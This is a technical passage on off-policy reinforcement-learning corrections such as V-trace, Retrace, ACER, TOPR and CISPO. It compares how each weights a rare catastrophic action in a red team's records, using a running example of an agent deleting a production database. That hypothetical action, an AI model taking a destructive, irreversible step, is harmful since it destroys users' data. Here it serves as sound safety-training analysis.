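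Suppose the agent now makes three tool calls. It opens the server's data directory, deletes something, and runs a routine status check. If it deleted the production database, the check fails and the agent receives a penalty of −1. The red team and the current policy are equally likely to open the directory, and both nearly always run the check, so those calls have a ratio of 1. On the second call, the red team deletes the database half the time, and the current policy does so one time in a million.

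A critic trained on the red team's records without correction assigns a value of −0.5 to the state after opening the directory. For the current policy, the correct value is −0.000001. The agent may therefore learn to avoid the directory, although it would almost never delete the database there. Weighting the first call by its own ratio does not help, since that ratio is 1. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "advantage staleness".

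Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that ordinary critic training converges to the behaviour policy's value. They also estimated the gap between this and the current policy's value while training a language model on mathematics with data that was about five versions old. Under PPO, the average rewards of the two policies differed by 0.06 to 0.08 for most of the run. The gap was largest near the start of a response, where most of the text was still to come. It could be much larger with a red team's records, as the −0.5 shows.

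### The V-trace target

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced V-trace in *IMPALA*, which describes a system where many copies of an agent collect experience while a central learner updates the policy. The copies lag a few updates behind, so their data are slightly off-policy. V-trace moves the critic's estimate for a recorded state x_s towards the target

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) δ_t

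where the sum runs over the next n steps, starting at t = s, and

δ_t = w_t (r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t))

w_t = min(ρ̄, ρ_t)

c_t = min(c̄, ρ_t)

As before, ρ_t is the exact importance ratio of the action at step t. The trainer chooses the caps ρ̄ and c̄.

V(x_s) is the critic's current estimate, and the remaining terms correct it. The bracket in δ_t is the temporal-difference error, which is positive if a step went better than the critic's estimate. The weight w_t scales that error by how much more or less likely the current policy was to take the action than the behavior policy. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but γ is 1 in the calculations below unless stated otherwise.

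The product of the c's determines how much an error at step t affects the value target for the earlier state x_s. It has one factor for each action from step s up to step t − 1, so when t = s it has no factors and equals 1.

When the data are on-policy and both caps are at least 1, every weight is 1. The values of the intermediate states then cancel, and the target is the sum of the next n rewards plus the value of the state that follows them.

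### The policy that the critic evaluates

The critic stops changing once the weighted errors average to zero. Averaging over the behaviour policy's actions multiplies each weight by μ(a), and

μ(a) × min(ρ̄, π(a)/μ(a)) = min(ρ̄μ(a), π(a))

Espeholt and colleagues prove that V-trace learns the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(ρ̄μ(a), π(a)), at least when the critic can store a separate value for every state. The other cap, c̄, affects only the speed of learning and the amount of noise. Capping the c's is important because V-trace multiplies them together.

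The folder probabilities from the earlier example show the effect of ρ̄ at the second step. The first row matches the current policy and the last row matches the red team.

| Cap ρ̄ | Temporary folder | Old logs | Production database | Value learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | −0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0000025 | −0.0000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.00002 | −0.00002 |
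| 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.399 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| 0.000002 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At the usual cap of 1, the critic evaluates a policy that is still extremely safe. A very low cap shrinks the weights on the safe records until the critic evaluates the red team's policy instead. The weight on the deletion stays at 0.000002 in every row. In the last row, all the records have that weight, so the critic would learn extremely slowly.

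### The policy update

V-trace updates the policy in the direction

w_s (r_s + γv_(s+1) − V(x_s)) ∇log π(a_s)

The bracket is the estimated advantage, so the gradient coefficient is w_s. A cap of 1 reduces the folder listing's ratio of 5,000 to 1, and it leaves the deletion's ratio of 0.000002 unchanged. (*LlamaRL* (2025) uses a similar cap, usually between 2 and 10, in a policy loss for language models.)

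The advantage uses v_(s+1), the target for the next state, because Espeholt and colleagues show that v_s already contains the weight of the action at step s. With v_s in the bracket, the ratio would be applied twice, and the deletion's coefficient would be 0.000002 squared, or 4 × 10⁻¹².

Unlike PPO's clipping, V-trace never sets a small coefficient to zero, so a penalty of a million points would still give a push of about −2. But the IMPALA experiments also limited rewards to between −1 and 1 on single tasks, and used a formula to squash them to between −0.3 and 5 on a set of 30 tasks. That formula would turn the million-point penalty into −0.3.

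### How much the correction helps

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with three alternatives on five tasks in a 3D game environment. The first applied the capped weight to the policy update but trained the critic without correction. The second used no importance weights but added 0.000001 during the gradient calculation to keep log π(a) from becoming extremely negative. The third made no correction. They ran all four methods with fresh data only, and then with half of every batch drawn from a store of 10,000 old trajectories, which made the data more off-policy.

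The table gives the average score of the three best hyperparameter settings, first with fresh data and then with old data mixed in:

| Task | V-trace | Weighted policy update only | Small constant | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 → 47.1 | 51.8 → 54.7 | 44.2 → 30.4 | 40.3 → 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 → 35.8 | 35.9 → 34.4 | 27.3 → 30.2 | 29.1 → 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 → 34.5 | 25.4 → 26.4 | 4.3 → 3.9 | 5.0 → 2.8 |
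| Finding goals | 229.2 → 250.8 | 215.8 → 204.8 | 107.7 → 101.5 | 94.9 → 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 → 46.9 | 43.7 → 41.6 | 41.5 → 37.6 | 16.1 → 11.2 |

Only V-trace improved on every task when old data were added, and it then had the best score on four of the five. Without any correction, old data made every score worse. Correcting the critic as well as the policy update clearly mattered on some tasks, such as laser tag, though not in the water maze. Espeholt and colleagues also tried 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄, and 1 worked best.

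If the version with the small constant puts it inside the logarithm, the gradient coefficient becomes π(a)/(π(a) + 0.000001). The coefficient shrinks as the action becomes rarer, from 0.5 at a probability of one in a million to about 0.001 at one in a billion. This version still did far worse than V-trace on the laser tag and goal-finding tasks, which suggests that shrinking the updates for rare actions isn't enough to make old data safe to use.

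All the old data came from earlier versions of the same agent, and none of the tasks involved a rare catastrophe. The results are good evidence that V-trace works with moderately old data, but they provide little evidence about learning from a disaster that the agent would almost never cause.

### When the penalty arrives a step later

In the three-step example, the penalty arrives one step after the deletion. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the states in which the agent opens the directory, deletes something and runs the check. With both caps at 1, the weights are 1, 0.000002 and 1. If the critic starts with a value of 0 everywhere, the only nonzero error is the one at the third step:

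δ₃ = 1 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −1

The targets for the three states are then

v₃ = δ₃ = −1

v₂ = δ₂ + c₂δ₃ = 0 + 0.000002 × (−1) = −0.000002

v₁ = δ₁ + c₁δ₂ + c₁c₂δ₃ = 0 + 0 + 1 × 0.000002 × (−1) = −0.000002

The penalty reaches x₃ at full strength, but it is multiplied by the deletion's ratio before it reaches any earlier state. Once the critic has learned that x₃ is worth −1, the third error is zero and the penalty arrives through the second error instead. That error is 0.000002 × (−1 − 0), which is the same −0.000002. Raising c̄ changes nothing, because the ratio is already below the cap.

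This is the right estimate of the current policy's value. Half of the red team's records contain the deletion, so the average first target for x₁ is −0.000001, which is exactly the agent's expected return from that state. (With ρ̄ = 1, further training moves the estimate to −0.0000025, as the table of caps shows.) A critic that gave x₁ a value of −0.5 would be estimating the red team's expected return.

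It does little to teach avoidance, though. The policy update for the deletion is 0.000002 × (−1), and the update for opening the directory is also −0.000002. The status check gets the largest update because it has an advantage of −1 and a weight of 1, so at first the agent learns to avoid the one call that revealed the damage. This mistake corrects itself once the critic predicts −1 in x₃, because the check's advantage is then zero. By that point the critic has learned that a server without its database is a terrible state, but the policy has learned almost nothing about how to avoid it.

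### V-trace in language-model training

V-trace handles delayed rewards less well in language models, because every token adds a factor to the product of c's. With a cap of 1, ratios above 1 cannot offset those below it. If the logarithms of the token ratios have a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier calculation, the average capped factor is 0.98. The product then averages 0.45 over 40 tokens and less than two billionths over 1,000. Even without a catastrophic action, a reward at the end of a long response barely affects the value of its opening.

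Zhao and colleagues point out that a shorter window doesn't solve the problem, because a reward outside the window can't enter the target directly. BRACE multiplies at most 100 ratios and gives everything after that the same weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step web research, it scored 0.269, against 0.206 for PPO and 0.245 for the best of the other methods they tested. In a separate comparison, they removed the limit of 100, which makes the target similar to V-trace's, and the score levelled off at about 0.33 instead of 0.39.

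With this limit, tokens in a red team's records that are within 100 tokens of the deletion still receive the penalty multiplied by 0.000002. For tokens further back, the product no longer includes the deletion's ratio, so they receive the full penalty if the other ratios are 1. The critic would then rate the early part of the task as dangerous and the moments just before the deletion as safe.

Hu and colleagues tested V-trace itself, with every cap at 1. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics with Python and a three-billion-parameter model on questions that require a search tool, using data up to 8 and 14 versions old respectively. These are the average scores in percent:

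| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| Decoupled PPO | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC with an uncorrected critic | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

V-trace performed only slightly better than PPO, and decoupled PPO performed better than both. The comparison slightly disadvantages V-trace because it ran without the advantage normalisation that PPO had. Correcting the critic still looks worthwhile, since COPC scored two to four points lower when Hu and colleagues turned off its critic correction.

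COPC corrects the critic by multiplying each temporal-difference error by its own ratio, limited to between 0.8 and 1.28, without multiplying ratios together. This raises the deletion's weight in the critic from 0.000002 to 0.8. Hu and colleagues prove which policy's value the critic then learns. For the folder example, their formula gives a policy that deletes the production database 42% of the time, so the record substantially affects the critic. But COPC also discards the policy gradient of any token whose ratio is outside the same range, so the deletion itself contributes no policy gradient. Opening the directory does contribute one, until the critic predicts the penalty.

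*Align and Filter* (2026), another method for training on slightly old data, uses V-trace to calculate advantages once, for the policy at the start of an update, and then uses them for several steps. IMPALA recalculates them at every step, but neither schedule changes the weight on a rare action.

### Retrace and the value of an action

V-trace has to weight the deletion because V(x₂) averages over everything the agent might do in x₂. An action-value function, Q(x, a), gives the average total reward if the agent takes action a in state x and follows its policy afterwards. Because Q(x, a) takes a as given, the probability of a doesn't matter, and an action-value critic can learn from the recorded deletion at full weight.

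Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) proposed a method of this kind, called Retrace, in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. For an action a₀ in state x₀, its target is

Q(x₀, a₀) + Σ γ^t (c₁ × … × c_t) (r_t + γQ_π(x_(t+1)) − Q(x_t, a_t))

where the sum starts at t = 0, Q_π(x) is the average of Q(x, a) over the current policy's actions, and c is λ min(1, ρ). The setting λ, between 0 and 1, shortens the reach of later errors, and is 1 below. The product starts with c₁, the coefficient of the next action, so a₀ has no weight.

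In the three-step example, the first targets are:

| Recorded action | Ratio | V-trace target for the state | Retrace target for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the directory | 1 | −0.000002 | −0.000002 |
| Delete the production database | 0.000002 | −0.000002 | −1 |
| Run the status check | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Retrace assigns the deletion its full penalty and still rates opening the directory as almost harmless for this agent. Munos and colleagues prove that Retrace's expected update converges to the current policy's action values under any behaviour policy, when the current policy is fixed and each state-action pair has its own value. V-trace with a finite cap generally converges to the value of a slightly different policy.

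Older methods fit the same formula with a different c:

| Method | c | Needs μ(a) | Converges for any two policies | Weight of the penalty when it reaches the first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | ρ | Yes | Yes, but noisily | 0.000002 |
| Q(λ) with off-policy corrections | λ | No | No | 1 |
| Tree-backup | λπ(a) | No | Yes | 0.000001 |
| Retrace | λ min(1, ρ) | Yes | Yes | 0.000002 |

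Tree-backup could be useful when a person wrote the dangerous command by hand and μ(a) is unknown, but it cuts off later rewards even when the data are nearly on-policy. On 60 Atari games with stored experience, Retrace scored best on 30 and tree-backup on 15.

Q(λ) passes the whole penalty back to the first call, but it is only reliable when the two policies are similar. At the second step of the example, the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities add up to 1.2. With γ at 0.99, the convergence guarantee then requires λ to be below about 0.008, which leaves almost no multi-step learning.

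### ACER's correction for large ratios

An action-value critic solves only half the problem, because the policy still has to learn from it. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016) combined Retrace with a policy gradient in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, which introduced an agent called ACER. Its update has two terms:

min(m, ρ) (Q_ret − V) ∇log π(a) + Σ π(b) max(0, 1 − m/ρ(b)) (Q(b) − V) ∇log π(b)

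Q_ret is the Retrace target for the recorded action a, and m is a cap, which Wang and colleagues set to 10 for Atari games. The sum runs over every action b available in the state, recorded or not, and uses the critic's estimates to restore what the cap removed.

The folder listing has a ratio of 5,000, so the cap cuts its weight to 10. The old policy listed the folder once in 10,000 times, so the first term contributes 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 on average. The second term contributes 0.5 × (1 − 10/5,000) = 0.499. They sum to 0.5, the listing's probability under the current policy, and no single record has a weight of 5,000.

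The deletion's ratio is far below 10, so its correction is zero. The first term contributes 0.5 × 0.000002 = 0.000001 on average. Lowering m to 0 would leave only the second term, which multiplies the critic's estimate by π(b), also 0.000001. No value of m gives the deletion more weight, because ACER's correction is designed to keep the policy gradient unbiased, and the unbiased gradient is tiny.

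ACER nearly matched the best Q-learning agents on Atari while using much less experience than an on-policy method. In tests on three simulated bodies, removing Retrace clearly hurt performance. Removing the cap on the importance ratios and its correction made no difference for a fish or a two-legged walker, but a humanoid with 21 controls could not stand up without them. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because more controls make the ratios noisier.

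### What an action-value critic retains

The critic's estimate of −1 for the deletion doesn't shrink as the agent becomes safer, which helps if the agent relapses. The average push on the deletion's logit is π(a)(Q(a) − V), the earlier softmax formula with the critic's estimate in place of the reward. If the deletion's probability climbs to 0.3, the push becomes 0.3 × (−1 + 0.3) = −0.21, even if the agent hasn't deleted another database. The trainer must keep the records in the training data, though. Lipton and colleagues found that Q-learning agents forget catastrophes once the examples leave the replay buffer.

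The factor π(a) comes from the policy gradient, so an agent that chooses actions directly from their values avoids it. If each action's probability is proportional to e^Q(a), a deletion with a penalty of 14 is e^(−14) times as likely as a safe action worth 0, or a little under one in a million. The penalty determines this ratio, however rare the deletion was before.

Language models don't usually work this way, and a critic with a separate output for every possible token would be large. They may not need one, because adding a token to a text always produces the same new text. The value of a token is therefore any immediate reward plus the discounted value of the text that includes it, so an ordinary critic trained with V-trace can supply the missing estimate. In the example, the critic would give the command a low value once it names the production database, but the standard policy update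 would then multiply that information by 0.000002.

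## Truncating, flooring and masking the weight on negative examples

V-trace caps large importance ratios and leaves small ones alone, so the recorded deletion keeps its coefficient of 0.000002. Other methods also change what happens at small ratios. Each of them replaces the ratio r with a weight f(r), so that one example contributes

f(r) A ∇log π(a)

and f(r) is the gradient coefficient. A cap limits the weight from above, a floor limits it from below, and a mask sets it to zero outside a chosen range. The trainer treats the weight as a constant when differentiating, so an example whose weight hits a cap or a floor still has a gradient, unlike one that PPO clips. The denominator of r is again the red team's recorded probability.

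### TOPR

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats good and bad examples differently. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, list its weights as

f = 1, if the advantage is positive

f = min(ρ, 1), if the advantage is negative

where ρ is the ratio for the whole response.

Positive examples don't need an importance ratio because log π(a) can't rise above 0, and the gradient on the action's logit, 1 − π(a), shrinks toward 0 as the action becomes certain. Negative examples lower log π(a), which has no lower bound, so TOPR uses the ratio to shrink their gradient as the action becomes unlikely.

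An experiment by Marek and Ryabinin supports the asymmetry. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using a fixed set of answers. Training was stable only when no answer had a negative reward. When a slightly inaccurate copy of the model instead generated new answers throughout training, using only positive rewards was the least stable option. Each update pulled the model towards the copy, which then received the updated weights, so the error compounded.

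A red team's archive is a fixed set of answers, so TOPR's cautious weighting of negative examples suits it. In ordinary training, TOPR's lack of weighting on positive examples may be a weakness. Marek and Ryabinin's hardest test trained a 30-billion-parameter model on text from a heavily compressed copy of itself. TOPR ended below 5% accuracy, as did most of the methods compared. They ran TOPR only once, and the test concerned numerical errors rather than stored answers.

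For the recorded deletion, TOPR gives all 40 tokens a coefficient of 0.000002. This avoids penalising the ordinary tokens at full strength, as a separate ratio for each token would, but the agent learns no more about the database than it would with exact weights. TOPR handles a relapse well, because when the deletion's ratio is 5,000, it reduces the ratio to 1 and keeps the example, whereas dual-clip PPO would discard it.

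*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) justifies playing down negative examples in a related method on the grounds that failures from a different policy aren't particularly worth learning from. That is sensible in mathematics, where a model makes plenty of its own mistakes. It is a poor assumption for the deleted database, because the agent's own attempts will almost never produce a similar failure to replace the recorded one.

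### CISPO, with and without a floor

MiniMax introduced CISPO in 2025 with its language model MiniMax-M1. CISPO limits the weight instead of the objective, so no token loses its gradient. The rare tokens that motivated this approach were mostly useful. Su and colleagues describe how words associated with reflection often appear where an answer could go in several directions. These words tend to exceed PPO's upper limit on the ratio after the first update, and PPO then discards them. The deletion is the opposite case, a bad action whose ratio is far too low.

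Published descriptions differ on whether CISPO has a floor. Marek and Ryabinin give its range as 0 to 2. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From log π to π*, give it a floor of 1 − ε, which is 0.8 at the usual setting. The recorded deletion has a coefficient of 0.000002 without the floor and 0.8 with it, so anyone using CISPO from a software library should check its lower limit.

The largest test of CISPO provides little evidence about that limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) chose CISPO for its recommended training recipe after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Switching the recipe to DAPO, which clips as PPO does but with a higher upper bound, led to similar final performance, so keeping the gradients of clipped tokens apparently mattered little there.

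Su and colleagues proposed a floor specifically for bad examples. Their method, GPPO, follows PPO except where PPO would set the gradient to zero. There it uses the nearer limit as the weight. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the coefficients are:

| Example | PPO | CISPO with a floor | GPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action, r = 0.000002 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad action, r = 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 5,000 |
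| Good action, r = 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.8 | 0.000002 |
| Good action, r = 5,000 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Both floors give the deletion nearly its full gradient. Like PPO, GPPO puts no upper limit on the weight of bad actions that have become more likely, so the folder listing from the earlier example could still dominate a batch. CISPO's cap applies to both positive and negative examples, which looks safer for a red team's data.

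In Su and colleagues' experiments, GPPO beat PPO-style clipping on a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark, and was more stable than CISPO. The size of the gradient stayed in a similar, narrow range with all three methods. Fu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained models on mathematics and averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

| Method | Coefficient for the recorded deletion | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
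|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| CISPO with a floor | 0.8 | 47.8 | 59.3 |
| GPPO | 0.8 | 45.6 | 55.0 |
| CE-GPPO | 0.6 | 49.2 | 59.0 |
| DGPO | 5 × 10⁻¹² or less | 52.7 | 62.0 |

CE-GPPO is GPPO with an adjustable floor, and DGPO is Fu and colleagues' own method. Training eventually collapsed with all three methods that use a floor. Fu and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, while Su and colleagues made eight in their mathematics training, so more of Fu and colleagues' tokens probably fell below the lower limit. That could explain the disagreement, though each group also found its own method best.

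### A permanent floor and the unbounded push

Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the floor's effect at low probabilities. They compare each update with ∇π(a), the gradient of the probability. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a), a coefficient of 0.8 on ∇log π(a) is equivalent to one of 0.8/π(a) on ∇π(a), which grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero.

The push on the deletion's own logit doesn't grow, but it doesn't fade from 0.8 either. The objective behind each weight shows why that matters. Because ∇r = r∇log π(a), a bad example with A = −1 and weight f(r) follows the objective whose slope with respect to r is −f(r)/r. With exact weights the objective is

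−r

which reaches its maximum of 0 when the agent never takes the action. With a floor of 0.8, the objective is the same down to r = 0.8, and below that it is

−0.8 × (1 + log(r/0.8))

which has no maximum. At r = 0.000002 it is about 9.5, and it rises by another 0.55 every time the deletion's probability halves. A permanent floor therefore brings back the unbounded push of unweighted training at 80% of its strength.

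Flooring the weight also brings back the squeezing effect. In the example with three folders, a single step with a floor of 0.8 and a learning rate of 1 cuts the deletion's probability from 0.000001 to 0.00000023. The same step also cuts the probability of deleting the old logs from 0.1 to 0.055.

No weight improves this tradeoff, because a weight multiplies the whole step and so changes how far the policy moves but not the direction. With small steps against this one record, halving the deletion's probability always lowers the probability of the old logs by about a quarter. Exact weights avoid the damage only because they barely move the policy. With a permanent floor, the damage continues for as long as the record stays in the training data.

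A smaller floor only slows this down. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) includes Global-α in its comparisons, a rule that multiplies every negative advantage by the same constant. If the constant is 0.1 and there is no other weight, the deletion's coefficient is 0.1 at any probability, so the push is ten times weaker than without the constant but still unbounded.

DGPO makes the push fade instead. Below the lower limit, its mildest setting gives a bad example the coefficient

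r² / 0.8

which equals 0.8 at r = 0.8, so the weight has no sudden jump. For tokens just below the limit, this is a reasonable compromise between PPO's zero and a constant floor. For the deletion it gives 5 × 10⁻¹², far less than the exact weight. *GIPO* (2026) also keeps every gradient above zero, by replacing clipping with a smooth function of log r. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 would give the deletion a weight of about 4 × 10⁻³⁸. A method can therefore preserve every token's gradient, as these two do, and still teach the agent nothing about the deletion.

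Fu and colleagues rank CISPO's floor as less biased than PPO's zero. If bias means distance from the exact weight, that holds only for ratios between 0.4 and 0.8. At a ratio of 0.5, the floor of 0.8 is off by 0.3 and zero by 0.5. For the deletion, the floor is off by about 0.8 and zero by 0.000002.

### Powers of the ratio

Raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1 pulls every weight towards 1 without a hard limit. With an exponent of 0.25,

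0.000002^0.25 ≈ 0.038

and the folder listing's ratio of 5,000 becomes 8.4. One rule therefore strengthens the signal from the deletion and tames the listing.

The red team's policy takes an action with frequency μ(a), so its average weight in the update becomes

μ(a) × (π(a)/μ(a))^0.25 = μ(a)^0.75 × π(a)^0.25

which is a blend of the two policies. In the red team's records of the three folders, the deletion accounts for about 3% of the total weight, compared with 50% without weights and a millionth with exact weights.

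The objective behind this weight is −4r^0.25, which has a maximum of 0 at r = 0, so the push fades slowly as r approaches 0. When the deletion becomes a thousand times rarer, its coefficient falls only from 0.038 to 0.0067. An exponent of 0.5 gives a weaker push, with a starting coefficient of 0.0014, that fades faster.

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, studied such powers for systems that learn from logs of past decisions. They wanted to avoid the bias that a hard cap introduces. In one of their examples, there are 100 possible actions. The first succeeds 10% of the time, and each later action succeeds slightly less often than the last. The old policy chooses action 50 in 95% of cases and splits the rest evenly among the others. For a new policy that always takes the first action, each record of that action has a ratio of 1,980. A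 cap of 100 cuts the new policy's estimated success rate from 10% to 0.5%, while the estimate for always taking action 50 remains correct at 5.1%. A trainer who relies on these estimates will keep choosing action 50, although the first action succeeds almost twice as often.

They propose raising either the whole ratio or only its denominator to a power. Only the first version helps with the deletion. The tiny number is in the numerator, so applying the exponent only to the red team's 0.5 leaves the coefficient between 0.000001 and 0.000002. However, they prove theoretical guarantees only for the second version.

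The coefficient also depends on the implementation. Aouali and colleagues make the power part of the objective, so differentiating r^0.25 produces an extra factor of 0.25, and the deletion's coefficient is 0.0094 instead of 0.038.

### Truncated weights for software mismatch

Truncated importance sampling is now a common remedy for the mismatch between generation and training software. The trainer divides its own probability for a token by the one the generator recorded and caps the result, often at 2.

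Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this numerical mismatch from the mismatch that arises when the generator uses old weights. With a generator compressed to 8-bit numbers, the probabilities differed by about 2% per token, and this stayed roughly constant during training. With old weights, the difference grew a hundredfold as the trained model moved away. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on Countdown for 40 steps under each condition. Its accuracy, in percent, started at 8.2:

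| Correction | Compressed generator | Generator with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO with a recomputed denominator | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling and score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Fully on-policy training, for comparison | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Truncating the importance weights helped a lot in both conditions, but it didn't solve the problem of generating examples with old model weights. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 0.5%. Training began to go wrong at step 11, when the effective sample size dropped below half the batch. Li and colleagues' remedy includes copying the current model weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size drops that low. With this remedy, accuracy reached 51.9%, close to the 57.6% of on-policy training.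 A trainer can't do the same for a red team's archive, which is useful only because a different policy wrote it.

A cap of 2 doesn't change the weight on the deletion, since the ratio is already far below it. Recomputing the PPO denominator would preserve the full gradient, but the correction can cancel that gradient because it multiplies each token by π_old/μ, as decoupled PPO does.

Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced, doesn't use a ratio. It subtracts the average of ∇log π(a) over the generator's own distribution:

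A × (∇log π(a) − Σ μ(b) ∇log π(b))

The subtracted sum is zero when training is on-policy. Off-policy, the sum would pull the model towards or away from the generator regardless of which answers succeeded, so subtracting it removes that pull.

Score centering would keep most of the signal from the deletion in the red team's records. If the reward is −1 for the deletion and 0 otherwise, the average push on the deletion's logit is −0.25, the same as with a baseline equal to the average reward in the records. Like a permanent floor, though, it has the flaw that the push doesn't fade as the deletion becomes rarer. The trainer would also need the red team model's probabilities for its most likely tokens, which don't exist for a command that a person wrote. Adding truncated weights, which worked best with old data, would again multiply the signal from the deletion by 0.000002.

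Tests of all these methods depend on which probabilities are used in the ratio's denominator. *Probe the Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which the denominator used probabilities that the trainer had recomputed with its own model. The clipping never took effect, so the supposedly corrected baseline was trained without any off-policy correction. The drop in performance disappeared when truncated importance sampling replaced this baseline. A floor would also have had no effect in that setup.

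### Masking strongly off-policy examples

Some methods remove an example when the two policies disagree too much. IcePop (Ling Team, 2025) keeps a token only if its ratio lies between 0.5 and 5, whatever the sign of its advantage. In the red team's records, deleting the temporary folder has a ratio of 3 and deleting the old logs has a ratio of 0.5, so the filter keeps both. It removes the deletion of the production database, so the agent would learn only from the harmless choices.

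GSPO's clipping masks whole responses. Marek and Ryabinin used a lower limit of 0.9997. If only the deciding token has an unusual ratio, a response containing the deletion would need more than 43,000 tokens to avoid being masked.

In ordinary training, silencing such examples costs little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a model with about a billion parameters that learned school mathematics from batches of 256 answers. The trainer made 32 successive updates from each batch, so the last updates used quite old data. There were two runs per method, and on-policy training scored 52.6%:

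| Method | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-style clipping | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| GSPO | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| No weight | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Exact weight per token, without clipping | 48.0 | 46.3 |

The methods that discard examples matched on-policy training, and the others lost several points. But a mask isn't always better than a cap. When Marek and Ryabinin compressed part of the generator's memory to 4-bit numbers, the 30-billion-parameter model's training collapsed late in the run with IcePop's mask, but remained stable with truncated importance sampling and reached 51%.

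These results make masking a sensible default when training a model on its own answers to math problems. None of the tests measured a rare, harmful action, so the results don't show that a discarded record of a catastrophe would have been useless.

### The coefficients compared

The table shows each method's coefficient, on the first pass over a batch, for the token that names the production database. The middle column is the original example, and the columns on either side show a relapse and a further improvement.

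| Method | Weight on a bad example | Deletion at 0.01 | Deletion at 0.000001 | Deletion at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | r | 0.02 | 0.000002 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| PPO | r, or 0 below 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPR | ratio of the whole response, at most 1 | 0.02 | 0.000002 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| CISPO without a floor | r, at most 2 | 0.02 | 0.000002 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| CISPO with a floor | r, between 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
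| Power of the ratio | r^0.25 | 0.38 | 0.038 | 0.0067 |
| No weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact weight gives the correct gradient of the average reward. TOPR and CISPO without a floor use the same weight here but are biased in other cases. TOPR gives good examples too much or too little weight because it ignores their ratios, and CISPO gives too little weight to actions that the agent has come to favour. PPO's bias on the deletion is only 0.000002, but it grows to 0.6 if the deletion's probability rises to 0.3.

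The remaining methods count the deletion more heavily than the average reward justifies, by a factor of about 19,000 with the fourth root, 400,000 with the floor and 500,000 with no importance weight. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) analyses training without ratios as training toward a different target policy, not as a flawed estimate of the usual gradient. A developer who considers one deletion in a million attempts too many may want such a target, but should choose it deliberately. A floor of 0.8 comes from PPO's clip range and doesn't reflect how harmful it is to lose a database.

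The fourth root is the only weight in the table that gives a substantial push when the deletion's probability is one in a million and still lets the push fade as the probability falls. At a learning rate of 1, with a separate logit for each action, it would take roughly 10 to 20 uses of the record to halve that probability, and each later halving would take about 19% more uses than the one before. Every halving takes less than one use with the floor, while the first takes at least 250,000 with exact weights. The experiments with powers concerned logged decisions, not language models, so it is an open question whether the fourth root would keep an agent's training stable.

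## Adding a separate loss on the catastrophic action

A trainer can also leave the reinforcement learning update alone and add a second term for the recorded deletion. The agent then learns its ordinary tasks from its own attempts, and the stored records affect only the new term. This mixed objective is

J − λL

where J is the average reward on the agent's own attempts, L is the average loss on the stored records, and λ sets how much that loss counts.

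The loss depends on π(a), the current model's probability for the recorded token, and not on the red team's probability. It has no importance ratio to shrink the gradient, and neither PPO's clipping nor GRPO's normalisation applies to it. The method therefore works even for a command that a person typed by hand. The trainer can also apply the loss to the deciding token alone, so the other 39 tokens aren't penalised as they are under GRPO.

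*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) used the same structure for good examples. It added a loss to Q-learning that pushed the value of each demonstrated action above the values of the other actions by a margin. It applied this loss only to the demonstrations, not to the agent's own data.

### What the mixed objective maximises

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning plus an imitation loss on good examples maximises the average reward minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrators and the current policy. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match. The paper concludes that a trainer can optimise the reward and the penalty together without intrinsic conflict.

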